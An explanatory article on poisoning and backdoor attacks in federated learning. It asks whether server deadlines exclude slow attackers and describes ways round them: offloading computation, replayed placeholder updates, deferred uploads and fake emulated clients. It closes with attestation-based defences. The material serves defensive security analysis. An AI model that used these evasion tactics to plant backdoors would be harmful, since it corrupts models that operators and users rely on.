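# Slow attackers in federated learning: how late and replayed updates keep a poisoning client in training, and how servers can respond

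## How a federated server picks clients, waits for them and drops the late ones

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many phones, hospitals or companies hold, without bringing the data together. A central server sends the current model to the participants, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back the resulting change, and the server merges the changes into a new model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed and named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They intended it for tasks such as next-word prediction on a phone's keyboard, where people would rather not upload the most useful training data. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, list Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's "Hey Siri" voice recognition among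 the products that use it.

The server never sees the data behind an update, so it accepts each update largely on trust. An attacker who controls a client can send one designed to do damage. Some of these harmful updates take far longer to compute than honest ones, and many servers ignore updates that arrive after a time limit. A limit meant for slow phones might therefore shut out slow attackers too. Whether it does depends on which clients the server picks, how long it waits, what a late client loses, and how soon that client is picked again.

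### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round t the server holds a global model, which is a long list of numbers, its parameters, written w(t). Out of N clients the server picks K at random and sends each of them w(t) with instructions for training. Client k then runs stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure that adjusts the parameters slightly after each small batch of examples, for one or more passes over its own data. It ends with parameters w_k. Its update is the difference between what it ended with and what it received:

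Δ_k = w_k − w(t)

The client uploads Δ_k. The server averages the K updates, which is the step known as aggregation, and adds the average to the old model:

w(t+1) = w(t) + (1/K) × (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_K)

The next round starts from w(t+1). With K = 50, the server adds one fiftieth of each update to the global model. If only 46 updates arrive and the server goes ahead, it divides by 46, so each update counts slightly more.

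McMahan and colleagues weighted each client by the number of examples it had trained on. Security research commonly uses equal weights, as in the formula above. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain in *BackFed*, a test suite for attacks on federated learning, that a malicious client could otherwise claim a huge dataset to gain influence.

Averaging the parameters of separate neural networks works in federated learning only because every client in a round starts from the same model. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small digit-recognition networks on different data and averaged each pair. The average was a bad model when the two networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. An update that a client computed from an older global model only partly shares this common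 starting point, so late updates are a problem even when nobody is attacking.

### Deadlines and over-selection

If the server waits for all K clients, the round lasts until the slowest one finishes. Meta's *Papaya* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) found that training times across millions of phones varied by more than a factor of a hundred. With 1,000 phones in a round and no spares, the average round lasted 21 times as long as the average phone took to train. Some clients never answer. A phone typically takes part only while it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network, and it stops if its owner picks it up.

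Servers deal with this by setting a deadline and inviting more clients than they need. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes both practices in Google's phone system. The server invited a few hundred phones to a round and waited for them within a reporting window. It updated the model if enough phones reported in time and otherwise abandoned the round. It ignored stragglers, meaning clients that answer much later than the others, for whatever reason. Between 6 and 10 percent of phones dropped out of an average round through errors, lost connections or a change in eligibility, so the server typically invited 130 percent of its target, a practice called over-selection. Rounds for one keyboard model took two to three minutes.

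Meta's engineers used the same 30 percent surplus, inviting 1,300 phones to get 1,000 updates, and capped each phone's training at four minutes. Collecting a million updates took 131 hours without over-selection and 19 hours with it. But the model learns less from phones that repeatedly finish too late, and slow phones often hold the most data.

With over-selection, a client is late if enough other clients report before it, however quickly it finishes. This can be a much stricter test than a fixed deadline. In one group of phones for which Bonawitz and colleagues published logs, 75 percent of training sessions ended in a successful upload. In another 22 percent, the phone finished training but the server refused the result because the window had already closed. A server that invites 130 clients and keeps the first 100 will turn away about 23 percent of them even if every phone works perfectly.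 Most of the refused phones were therefore probably not slow by any absolute standard, and had only reported after the first hundred or so.

### A server for the arithmetic

The calculations from here on use an invented server with N = 1,000 clients. It picks K = 50 of them at random for each round and closes the round 120 seconds after sending out the model. An honest client trains for 60 seconds and uploads for 20, so its update arrives after 80 seconds, 40 seconds before the deadline. A client with the same upload time misses the deadline if it computes for more than 100 seconds.

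Each client has a 1 in 20 chance of selection in any round, so it waits an average of 20 rounds for its next turn, which take at most about 40 minutes. The example has no over-selection. If the server instead invited 65 clients and stopped at the fiftieth update, honest clients would fill the round in about 80 seconds, and a client that needed 90 seconds would be too late even though it would finish before the deadline.

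How realistic are these times? Hard, Girgis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from straggler clients in federated learning*, published measurements from a Google system that trains phones to spot a spoken keyword:

| Share of phones at or below | Upload | Training | System overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.1 s | 26 s | 24 s |
| 75% | 7.6 s | 86 s | 33 s |
| 95% | 9.6 s | 180 s | 36 s |
| 99% | 15 s | 270 s | 40 s |

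The invented client's 60 seconds of training falls between the median and the 75th percentile for Google's phones. Its 20-second upload is slow by comparison, but the payload for Google's keyword model was only 1.3 megabytes. The example is unrealistic because all honest clients take the same time. On Google's figures, a 120-second deadline would exclude at least one in twenty honest phones on training time alone. Real deadlines often exclude honest clients, so a late answer is weak evidence of an attack.

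### What a late client loses

"Dropped" can mean several things in the literature, and for an attacker they differ a great deal.

The mildest penalty is to lose one round. The server leaves the late update out of the average, but the client stays eligible. Google's system worked this way in 2019. It chose among connected phones by reservoir sampling, which gives each the same chance, so a phone that had been late last time was no less likely to be picked. The server did suggest when a phone should reconnect, so a client could not simply decide to be back in the next round.

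The server may also pick a late client less often in future if it keeps a record of clients' speed or reliability and uses it to select them. A client that has missed several deadlines then waits longer for each new turn, though it still gets some. *Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation* (Nguyen, Rabbat and colleagues, 2021) mentions several designs that profile the speed of clients, and considers them impractical for very large deployments.

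The most severe outcome is removal from the pool, after which the server never selects the client again. The server can only enforce this if it recognises the client when it returns. Bonawitz and colleagues ruled out checking user identities because they wanted phones to take part anonymously. A server that keeps no lasting identifiers for its clients can refuse an update, but it can't remove the sender from the pool.

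In the invented system, a client that loses one round waits about 20 rounds for its next turn, so it would have about 25 turns over 500 rounds. If the server removed it after its first late answer, it would have only one. A deadline by itself only makes a client lose the round, so anyone who argues that deadlines "exclude" slow attackers has to specify whether they mean exclusion from one round or removal from training.

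### Servers that accept late updates

The servers described so far are synchronous, which means they wait for the clients of one round and average their updates before starting the next. Some servers have no rounds. Clients join and leave at any time, each one starts from whatever global model is current, and the server accepts its update whenever it arrives.

The purest form is the asynchronous server of Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Asynchronous Federated Optimization*, which produces a new global model after every single arrival. It mixes the client's model into its own by a weighted average:

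new global model = (1 − α) × old global model + α × client's model

where α is a number between 0 and 1. Nobody waits for anybody. The drawback, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, is that such a server cannot use secure aggregation, a family of techniques that let the server see only the sum of many updates and no individual one. Their own design, FedBuff, is semi-asynchronous. The server collects arrivals in a buffer and produces a new model when the buffer is full. Ten updates was a good size in their experiments. Meta put this design into production with a buffer of 100, and it gathered a million updates in 18 hours, about as fast as over-selection, without throwing away the work of slow phones.

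The drawback is staleness, written τ, which is the number of global model versions the server has produced between the one a client trained on and the one to which the server adds that client's update. Because staleness is measured in versions rather than seconds, the same delay makes an update more stale on a server that produces new versions more often.

Suppose the invented system has 50 client slots and refills each one as soon as its client finishes. An honest client takes 80 seconds, during which the other 49 slots deliver one update each. A slow client takes 400 seconds, during which the other slots deliver five updates each, or 245 in all. The two clients' updates then have the following staleness.

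| Server | When it makes a new version | τ, honest client (80 s) | τ, slow client (400 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, 120 s deadline | Once a round | 0 | Misses the round |
| Semi-asynchronous, buffer of 10 | Every 10 arrivals | 4 or 5 | 24 or 25 |
| Asynchronous | Every arrival | 49 | 245 |

The two values in the middle row depend on how full the buffer was when the client began. Both agree with a bound that Nguyen and colleagues derive, in which a buffer of size B divides the greatest possible staleness by B, with the result rounded up.

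Even the honest client's update is 49 versions old on the asynchronous server, so these servers have to tolerate some staleness. Many give older updates less weight. A server can also limit staleness. Huba and colleagues describe how Meta's server aborts a client that is still training once its staleness exceeds a configurable maximum. This maximum is also a deadline, but it is measured in versions.

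Designs differ in whether the server or the client keeps track of the model version the client received, and this matters for security. Meta's server records which version it gave to each client. In the algorithm that Xie and colleagues published, the client returns the version number along with its trained model, so a dishonest client could return a false number.

### Phones and organisations

How soon a late client gets another turn depends mostly on how many other clients there are. Avent and colleagues distinguish two settings. In cross-device training, the clients are between a million and ten billion phones or other small devices. The server picks perhaps 50 to 5,000 of them for each round, and training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds. A given device will probably take part only once, and the server usually cannot address it individually. In cross-silo training, the clients are typically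 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks. They are nearly always available, the server can address each one individually, and each can take part in every round.

If each round picks 1,000 of ten million phones, a phone is picked on average once in 10,000 rounds, and training is probably over by then. Phones were also picked rarely for Google's keyboard model, which drew on 1.5 million users over 3,000 rounds. That is 500 users a round, and since a round took a few hundred phones, each phone took part roughly once. An attacker who holds a single phone and misses a round may well not get another. A hospital that misses a round can be back minutes later. Unlike a phone, though, it is a known party that the other participants can question or expel.

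The invented system, with 1,000 clients and 50 places, falls between the two. It is more like the simulations that provide most of the evidence about attacks than like a deployed phone network. Dao and colleagues, for instance, run their image tests with 100 clients and 10 places, or 3,550 clients and 30 places. Clients in such simulations return far more often than real phones do, so results that depend on an attacker taking part repeatedly apply poorly to cross-device training.

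### What the attacker controls

Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a model through its training. An attacker builds a poisoned update to make the global model worse in general or to plant a backdoor in it. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. For example, an image classifier might work normally until a small pattern of pixels appears in a corner, and then give the answer the attacker wants. The usual measure of a backdoor's effectiveness is the attack success rate, the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model gives that answer. Dao and colleagues distinguish data poisoning, in which the attacker adds altered examples to a client's dataset and trains on them, from model poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with the training process or edits the update directly.

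The attacker here controls only some of the clients. It can change their data, training procedure and updates, and can have them share information with each other. It cannot alter the server or read what honest clients send. The server follows its rules and has no private set of clean data to test against. These assumptions are close to those of Dao and colleagues, who give the attacker 10 percent of the clients. In the invented system that would be 100 clients, of which five on average would be in any round. Across ten million phones it would be a million compromised devices, which would be very hard for an attacker to achieve.

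Dao and colleagues also assume that the server can inspect each update separately, which is not always true. Under secure aggregation, the server sees only sums of updates, so it can record when a client answered but cannot examine that client's update. The server also doesn't observe the training itself. Google's system used an Android feature to check that the phone and app were genuine, which Bonawitz and colleagues say gives "some protection" against compromised devices. Without such a check, an update that arrives after 80 seconds might come from 60 seconds of training on a phone, a much heavier computation on a rented graphics processor, or no fresh training at all.

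## The case that deadlines keep slow attacks out

Researchers mostly test poisoning attacks in simulations, where a round usually ends once every simulated client has finished. A deployed server stops waiting at a deadline. If an attack needs ten minutes of computing and the round lasts two, its success in a simulation is poor evidence that it would work in practice. Dao and colleagues make this objection most directly, writing in their abstract that "most backdoor attacks require excessive training time and computation", which leaves the attacks vulnerable to time limits on the server. Another version of the abstract softens "most" to "often". Neither version gives a figure for "excessive". Whether the objection holds depends on which attacks are slow, how slow they are, and how much an attacker could still do without them.

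### Why some triggers take longer to make

The kind of backdoor that takes the least computation uses a fixed trigger. The attacker pastes the same small patch onto some of a client's training images, changes their labels to a chosen target, and trains the model as usual. Pasting the patch takes almost no time. But the attacker picks the patch without using the model, so the model has to memorise an arbitrary link between patch and label, which later training on honest data easily breaks.

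Other attacks fit the trigger to the model. *A3FL* (2023), which introduced the attack of the same name, describes fixed triggers as more efficient but usually less effective. Its own attack adjusts the trigger step by step against the current global model, and also optimises it to survive on a global model whose training directly counteracts it. Each adjustment takes a pass through the network and back, much like a step of ordinary training. Another attack, IBA, trains a second neural network, called a generator, whose output serves as the trigger. In both attacks, the malicious clients work out a trigger and share it among themselves each round. A client that does this work itself has to fit it in before the deadline:

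arrival time = time to compute the trigger + training time + upload time

Dao and colleagues criticise IBA in particular because it trains its generator until the trigger reaches a set success rate, so the training has no fixed length. In a simulation the training can run until it finishes, but on a real system the round may close first.

Federated learning systems other than Google's and Meta's phone systems also have time limits. The documentation of OpenFL, an open-source framework for federated learning, describes a timer that can be set to a maximum time for a task. BackFed also lets users set a client timeout in their experiments.

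### What a deadline would remove

For their main image test, Dao and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They first trained a classifier for 2,000 rounds without an attacker, and it reached 74 percent accuracy. The attacker, who controlled 10 of the 100 clients, then sent poisoned updates for 300 rounds. On average, one of the ten places in each round went to a malicious client, so each malicious client had about 30 turns. The success rates below are averages over the last 30 of the 300 rounds.

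When the server simply averaged the updates, the fixed trigger reached 58.2 percent, A3FL 96.9 percent and IBA 100 percent. An edge-case attack, which uses rare inputs as its trigger, reached 46.6 percent. An attack that splits the trigger into fragments and gives each malicious client one reached 37.8 percent.

The fragment attack had looked much stronger in its original tests, which assumed that the server selected all the attackers together at regular intervals. When Dao and colleagues restored that condition, the attack's success rate rose again. Much of the difference therefore came from an assumption about when malicious updates reach the server. This supports the suspicion that laboratory tests overstate how well attacks work, although the experiment did not test deadlines.

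A3FL and IBA were also the hardest to filter out. Dao and colleagues tested seven aggregation rules meant to resist poisoning and six detectors meant to discard malicious updates. On CIFAR-10, IBA still had a 100 percent success rate against six of the rules and all six detectors. Krum, a rule that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, cut the fixed trigger's success rate to 5.1 percent but made no difference to IBA's.

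Unlike a filter, a deadline depends only on when an update arrives, so an attacker gains nothing by making a late update resemble an honest one. A server could therefore use a filter against attacks that are quick to compute and a deadline against those that are slow to compute. This is probably the best argument for deadlines, because it doesn't require them to stop every attack.

BackFed's results allow a rough estimate of how much a deadline would help if it shut out every A3FL and IBA update and let in everything else. For each aggregation rule, the table shows the highest success rate among all five attacks, then among the three that would remain. FEMNIST is a collection of handwritten letters and digits.

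| Server's rule | CIFAR-10, all five | CIFAR-10, without A3FL and IBA | FEMNIST, all five | FEMNIST, without A3FL and IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 100% | 58.2% | 97.6% | 91.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 100% | 82.6% | 99.9% | 93.0% |
| Norm clipping | 100% | 48.9% | 98.0% | 93.8% |
| Krum | 100% | 32.5% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Robust learning rate | 64.5% | 23.4% | 73.9% | 0.3% |

Trimmed mean discards the most extreme values of each parameter before averaging. Norm clipping limits the size of each update. The robust learning rate reverses the server's step on parameters where too few clients agree on the direction.

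On CIFAR-10 the deadline helps a good deal, especially together with Krum. On FEMNIST it hardly helps, because the edge-case attack has no trigger to compute and did almost as well as IBA. Few operators would want to use the robust learning rate on FEMNIST, the apparent exception in the last row, because it reduced the model's accuracy from 74.8 to 27.9 percent even without an attack.

The CIFAR-10 figures are also somewhat too favourable to deadlines. Dao and colleagues noticed that optimised triggers could fool the CIFAR-10 model up to 60 percent of the time before the attacker had poisoned anything, because the optimisation had found patterns that the model already misread. An attacker needs only a copy of the model to find such patterns, and the server sends one to every client it selects. Shutting out all of IBA's updates might therefore reduce its success only to about 60 percent, well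 above the 32.5 percent listed for Krum in the table.

### How much slower the attacks are

*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, found that the slowest attack took 97 times as long as normal training. On the invented server, where an honest client trains for 60 seconds and a round lasts two minutes, an attack that slow would need 97 minutes of computing, so its update would miss any sensible deadline.

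However, the figure is specific to the Fang attack, which plants no backdoor and only tries to make the model less accurate. The version that Zhang and colleagues describe targets servers that use Krum. The attacker repeatedly runs its own copy of Krum on candidate updates until it finds a harmful one that Krum would choose, and this search accounts for most of the attack's running time.

The honest training in the comparison was also very short. Zhang and colleagues timed the attacks on LeNet-5, a small network for recognising digits, and averaged the time per epoch over 300 rounds. They used FedSGD, in which an honest client takes one training step per round. Most federated clients take many steps per round, but the Fang attack searches for its harmful update once per round regardless of how many steps the client takes.

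If one honest step takes one unit of time, the attack took 97 units, of which 96 were extra. An honest client that makes five passes over 2,000 examples in batches of 64 takes 160 steps. A malicious client that did the same training plus the 96 extra units of work would need 256 units, or 1.6 times as long. On the invented server, it would compute for 96 seconds, upload for 20, and finish 4 seconds before the deadline. This is a rough estimate, because search time and training time may not grow at the same rate on a larger network. Still, the same attack can look far too slow or just fast enough, depending on how much work honest clients do.

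An attack meets the deadline if

attack's computing time ÷ honest training time ≤ (deadline − upload time) ÷ honest training time

On the invented server the right-hand side is (120 − 20) ÷ 60, or about 1.67. The table applies this limit to several attacks.

| What the client does | Computing time | Arrival | Before the 120 s deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains honestly | 60 s | 80 s | Yes |
| Trains, then reverses its update | About 60 s | About 80 s | Yes |
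| Fang attack, with 160 honest steps | 96 s | 116 s | Yes, just |
| Trains for three times as many passes | 180 s | 200 s | No |
| Fang attack, at the measured ratio of 97 | 5,820 s | 5,840 s | No |

The same question about the baseline applies to other slow attacks in the benchmark. Alternating minimisation, which switches between making an update harmful and making it look normal, was slow partly because it trained for several epochs in each round while the honest clients did a single step. Two others, MinMax and MinSum, search for a harmful update that is no further from the honest updates than those are from one another. They took less time than the Fang attack because a distance limit is simpler to satisfy than Krum's selection rule.

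The ratio of 97 doesn't cover A3FL or IBA, the attacks that did best in BackFed, because neither was among the 15 attacks. The times in BackFed's appendix are for the server, which needed between 0.33 and 0.58 seconds to aggregate a round of FEMNIST updates, depending on the rule. The claim that A3FL and IBA would miss real deadlines rests mainly on how they work and on Dao and colleagues' judgement that malicious clients often take too long. These are reasonable grounds for expecting the two attacks to be slow, but they don't establish which deadlines the attacks would miss.

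The time available for an attack also varies from phone to phone. In Google's keyword system, the median phone trained for 26 seconds and the phone at the 75th percentile for 86. With the 100 seconds of computing time that the invented server allows, an attack could take up to 3.8 times as long as honest training on the median phone, but only about 1.2 times as long on the slower one. A deadline late enough for slow honest phones therefore gives an attacker on a fast phone plenty of time, and an attacker who can move the work to faster hardware has even more.

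Many of the devices an attacker might take over have little computing power. Dao and colleagues warn that attacks which poison many rounds may need too much computing for small internet-connected devices. In the Fang attack, the attacker has to search for a long time because Krum would reject a cruder update. A filter can therefore slow an attack even when it fails to stop it, and a deadline then limits how long the attacker can search.

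### Attacks that take no longer than honest training

Many attacks let a client finish as fast as the honest ones, so a deadline cannot exclude that client without excluding honest clients too. In sign flipping, the client trains normally and then reverses its update, which moves the model away from what it should learn. The reversal takes one multiplication per parameter. In the Gaussian attack, the client sends random noise, which requires no training.

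Zhang and colleagues rank sign flipping, random noise and the Fang attack as the most effective of the untargeted attacks they tested. When they raised the malicious share of clients from 10 to 48 percent, the model's accuracy fell by 35 percent under sign flipping, 31 percent under the Fang attack and 15 percent under random noise. Sign flipping therefore did slightly more damage than the Fang attack, which took 97 times as long as normal training. Among the backdoor attacks, they rank an ordinary fixed trigger highest, though they tested no optimised triggers. These results count against the idea that the strongest poisoning attacks are generally the slowest, although BackFed supports it for backdoors on CIFAR-10.

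The simple attacks are often easier to filter. Zhang and colleagues found that Krum reduced the average success of targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 from 57.9 percent with plain averaging to 9.0 percent. That fits the proposal to combine a filter with a deadline, but all the protection against these attacks comes from the filter.

Model replacement is another fast attack. The client trains a backdoor into its model and then enlarges the update so that it outweighs the honest ones. Dao and colleagues tested a version in which the attacker attacks only once, with a fixed trigger. With plain averaging, its success rate reached 99.4 percent on CIFAR-10. Norm clipping, which limits the size of updates, reduced that to zero. They also tried model replacement on two language tasks, predicting the next word in Reddit comments and judging whether tweets were positive or negative. Its success rate stayed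 above 95 percent during the 200-round attack and was still that high 200 rounds after the attack ended. Enlarging the update takes only a multiplication, so on these tasks an attacker could do very well without slow optimisation.

Some newer attacks are also designed to need little computation. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) presents an attack that makes only minor changes to classical poisoning, and describes it as efficient for malicious clients to compute within a training round. But an attack with several backdoors can add work for clients, and a deadline could catch the resulting delay. *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (2025) includes a separate step in which clients train the triggers, and finds that the running time depends mainly on training at the clients and hardly at all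 on aggregation at the server.

In *Act in Collusion*, Liu, Man and colleagues (2024) analysed in more detail the overhead of a multi-target attack, in which one attacker controls several clients and gives each its own trigger and false answer. The attack adds two steps to normal training. In their experiments, every backdoor worked on more than 80 percent of triggered inputs, while some backdoors planted by earlier methods worked on less than 50 percent.

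The first step adds a faint pattern to one colour channel of an image. For an image with d pixels, this takes on the order of d × log d operations, or about 10,000 for a CIFAR image, which has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels. Liu and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to train on one image is proportional to the number of parameters in the network. ResNet-18, a network they use, has about 11 million parameters, so by that estimate, making the trigger adds roughly a thousandth to the computation needed to train on the image.

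In the second step, each malicious client replaces some of its clean images with images that carry the other malicious clients' triggers, so that the backdoors interfere less when the server averages the updates. The paper calls this backdoor replay, but it doesn't involve resending old updates. Because the client replaces images instead of adding them, its batches stay the same size and each training step takes about as much computation as before.

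Liu and colleagues conclude that neither step raises the computational complexity of training. The attacker's computation therefore grows in the same way as an honest client's when the network or the batch gets larger. The attack can still take longer, because this kind of analysis leaves out constant factors. In their experiments, clients trained on clean samples for two passes and on poisoned samples for six. If the six passes cover a malicious client's whole dataset, that client needs three times as long as an honest one.

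On the invented server, that client would train for 180 seconds and arrive after 200, well past the deadline. On a phone as fast as the median in Google's system, it would train for 78 seconds and arrive after 98, well before the deadline. The attacker could also make fewer passes, though that would presumably weaken the backdoor. Liu and colleagues ran their experiments on a server with four A100 graphics processors, but the attack they describe would run on hijacked cameras, vehicles and other small devices. To find out whether a deadline would stop it, an operator would have to time both the attack and normal honest training on those devices.

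## The case that a slow attacker can stay in

The server can use a deadline to check when an update arrives, but not which machine computed it, when the work began or which global model the work started from. An honest client meets the deadline by training promptly on the model it has just received, but an attacker can meet it in other ways.

A slow attacker can run its computation on faster hardware. It can send a placeholder, a replayed update that takes almost no time to prepare, while the poisoned one is still unfinished. And it can make a deferred upload, holding the finished poisoned update until the server next selects the client. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is sceptical of most poisoning research and assumes fixed-length rounds that leave slow clients behind. Yet it concludes only that an attacker with a slow method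 needs extra computing power, which can be bought.

### One timeline for the three responses

Suppose an attack takes 300 seconds of computing, five times as long as honest training on the invented server. The upload takes 20 of the round's 120 seconds, so the computation has to fit into 100:

required speed-up = computing time ÷ (deadline − upload time) = 300 ÷ (120 − 20) = 3

Without that speed-up, the update is ready 300 seconds after round t opened. By then the server has closed rounds t and t+1 and is 60 seconds into round t+2. The table compares two malicious clients, one with hardware three times as fast and one without, in the case where the server happens to select the slow one again in round t+2.

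| Time | Client with faster hardware | Client without it | What the server can record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s, round t opens | Receives w(t) and starts the attack | Receives w(t) and starts the attack | It sent w(t) to both |
| 80 s | Still computing | Its placeholder arrives | An update, on time |
| 120 s, round t closes | Its poisoned update has just arrived | Still computing | A second update, on time |
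| 240 s, round t+2 opens | Not selected | Receives w(t+2), still computing from w(t) | It sent w(t+2) to the slow client |
| 300 s | – | Finishes and starts uploading | Nothing yet |
| 320 s | – | Its poisoned update arrives | An update, on time |

The deferred update arrives 80 seconds after the server sent out w(t+2), exactly when an honest client's would. The server would treat its staleness as 0, although it is actually 2. The server might still detect a replayed update from its contents, and an update that starts from an old model may do less harm, but the deadline does not catch either kind.

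The table's timing favors the attacker, because a client on the invented server has only a 5 percent chance of being selected in round t+2. If the attacker has to wait for that client's next turn, the attacker sends the poisoned update in round t+21 on average, when the update is 21 versions old.

An attacker with several clients doesn't have to wait as long. Dao and colleagues let malicious clients share updates, so the next malicious client the server selects can deliver the finished update. If 100 of 1,000 clients are malicious, the chance that the server selects at least one of them in a given round is about 99.5 percent, and the update would almost always go out in round t+2. With ten malicious clients, the chance is about 40 percent per round. These two cases are the ends of the range that Chen and colleagues consider realistic, 1 to 10 percent of all clients.

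### Moving the work to faster hardware

Many attacks need less than a threefold speed-up. *FTA* (2023) presents a backdoor attack with a trained trigger generator and reports that it took less than 30 percent longer than honest training. The paper also reports that Neurotoxin, an attack designed to make backdoors last, took about twice as long as honest training, because a Neurotoxin client does an extra honest training run. The table converts these ratios to the invented server and adds two attacks from the case for deadlines. Its last column applies if the server over-selects and stops after about 80 seconds, so the attacker has to keep pace with honest clients.

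| Attack | Computing time | Speed-up for a 120 s deadline | Speed-up with over-selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTA | Up to 78 s | None | Up to 1.3 |
| Neurotoxin | 120 s | 1.2 | 2 |
| Three times as many training passes | 180 s | 1.8 | 3 |
| The 300-second example | 300 s | 3 | 5 |
| Fang attack, at the measured ratio of 97 | 5,820 s | 58 | 97 |

The smaller figures are within the range of consumer devices. Chen and colleagues cite an image-recognition test that took 1.7 milliseconds on an iPhone 16 Pro and 3 milliseconds on a Samsung Galaxy Tab S8, a ratio of about 1.8, though the test measured running a model, not training it. An attacker may also use spare speed to strengthen the attack. In *Venomancer* (2024), another attack with a trained generator, training the generator more made the backdoor more effective but took more computation.

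Moving the work to a rented machine also takes time. If the phone has to forward the global model over the same 20-second link, 80 seconds remain for computing, and the required speed-up rises from 3 to 3.75. If the rented machine poses as the client and connects to the server directly, its upload may take only a second or two, and a speed-up of about 2.5 is enough.

A machine can pose as a client because nothing in federated averaging ties a client to a device. *SoK: When FL Clients Cannot Train* (2026), by Alkharsh, Abadi and colleagues, distinguishes the client that the server credits with an update from the executor, the machine that computed it. The paper reviews 29 systems in which the two differ by design. A wearable may hand its training to a smartphone, or a drone to a nearby network node. In ten of the systems, machines other than the client did all the training. A server that supports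 such arrangements can't treat outside computing as a sign of an attack. A valid signature doesn't rule out an attack either, because it shows who sent the update and that nobody altered it, but not what the executor did.

The attacker may not need a real device. Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, point out that an attacker can use free Android emulators to run many fake clients on one computer, with full control over them. This is much cheaper than breaking into phones, which requires getting past anti-malware software or paying for access to devices that someone else has hijacked. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) reaches the same conclusion about cost. Bonawitz and colleagues describe a similar setup that Google used for legitimate testing, in which cloud jobs emulated phones, ran the same code as the phones and communicated with a simulated server.

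Fake clients have no genuine training data, but Cao and Gong's attack needs none. Each fake client subtracts the current global model from a deliberately bad one and enlarges the difference, which is quick on any hardware. Adding one fake client for every ten genuine ones reduced accuracy by 32 percent on a dataset of shopping records, even though the server used trimmed mean. A slow backdoor attack usually trains on examples, so an attacker using fake clients would have to find suitable data elsewhere. This is easy for ordinary photographs but may not be for hospital scans or private messages.

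Offloading is therefore most realistic where the attacker can enrol clients freely and train on public data, or where it controls an organisation. For example, an intruder in a hospital's systems or a dishonest employee already has the hospital's data and its place in the training, and can perhaps use its servers too. Offloading is least realistic for malware confined to phones. Such malware would have to send the model, and often the owner's data, to another machine unnoticed, then return the result through an app that trains only while the phone is idle. If the data can't leave the phone, only the parts of the attack that don't use the data can run elsewhere.

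Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PoiSAFL*, go further and assume that the attacker has fast hardware. Their attack on semi-asynchronous servers trains a harmful model, then repeatedly retrains and rescales copies of it until they look acceptable. The threat model gives the attacker enough processing power to finish all this before the fastest honest client finishes ordinary training. The malicious updates therefore always have a staleness of 1, the lowest value as the paper counts it, so a server that gives stale updates less weight would not reduce the weight of these. The results show what an attacker with that much power could do, but not whether real attackers have it.

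Where an attacker does have it, a deadline can work in its favour. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, derive the expected share of malicious clients among those that answer, given how often each group takes part. On the invented server with 100 malicious clients, suppose these always finish in time and honest clients do so 75 percent of the time, the success rate in one of Google's published phone logs. The malicious share of the updates then rises from 10 percent to

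100 ÷ (100 + 0.75 × 900) = 12.9 percent

A stricter deadline would raise it further, because it would turn away more honest clients and no malicious ones.

### What attestation and timing checks could establish

A server can learn little about a client's hardware from when its update arrives. It might flag a cheap phone that answers implausibly fast, but an attacker with a fast machine can wait before uploading. A sudden change in a client's speed is also weak evidence. *Adaptive Deadline and Batch Layered Synchronized Federated Learning* (2025) notes that a device's computing speed can change dramatically between rounds, for instance because it is running other tasks.

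Hardware attestation gives better evidence. A protected part of a device signs a statement about the device or its software, and the server can check that statement. Google's phone system uses Android's version, which directly hinders attackers who run emulators on a rented machine. It protects less against real phones that an attacker controls. Bonawitz and colleagues mention farms of uncompromised phones that people use to steer a model, but leave that problem unsolved.

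*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) attests the training run as well. At the start of each round, the server sends every client a fresh random number. A recorder in the protected part of the client's processor logs the order in which the training program's steps run and how the program uses the data, weights and gradients. The recorder then signs the log, the update and the random number together. The server rejects the update if the log doesn't match the expected training or the number belongs to another round.

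This would obstruct all three responses. An update from a rented machine would have no matching log from the client's own processor, while a replayed update or a deferred upload would carry the wrong random number. Zhang, Jin and colleagues built a prototype on Raspberry Pi computers and report that it needs little extra running time or memory. But the design assumes that the protected hardware is sound, and it doesn't directly defend against physical attacks on the device.

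It also covers only the training run. In attacks such as A3FL and IBA, much of the slow work is computing the trigger. An attacker could do this elsewhere, add images that carry the trigger to the client's data, and let the approved program train on them. Since the server has no information about what a client's data should contain, a log of correct training on poisoned examples might well pass.

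Another approach checks the computation regardless of where it ran. *OPFL* (2026) repeats a sample of a client's training steps using multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that keeps the client's data private by letting several parties compute a result without revealing their inputs. A client that rented a graphics processor for the prescribed training should pass this audit, but one that sent an old or invented update would risk being caught.

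Such a check needs evidence about the computation itself. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) ties each client's signed input to one training round, so no one can reuse a signed message in another round. But a malicious client holds its own signing key and could sign old numbers again for the current round. In the recorder of Zhang, Jin and colleagues, the signature covers a log of the training, and the client's ordinary software cannot produce that signature.

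### When a placeholder is worth sending

Sending a placeholder update is useful only if missing a round would count against the client later. Google's system, as Bonawitz and colleagues described it in 2019, did not consider missed rounds when selecting clients. An attacker could therefore stay silent safely, whereas a placeholder would have given the server an update to examine.

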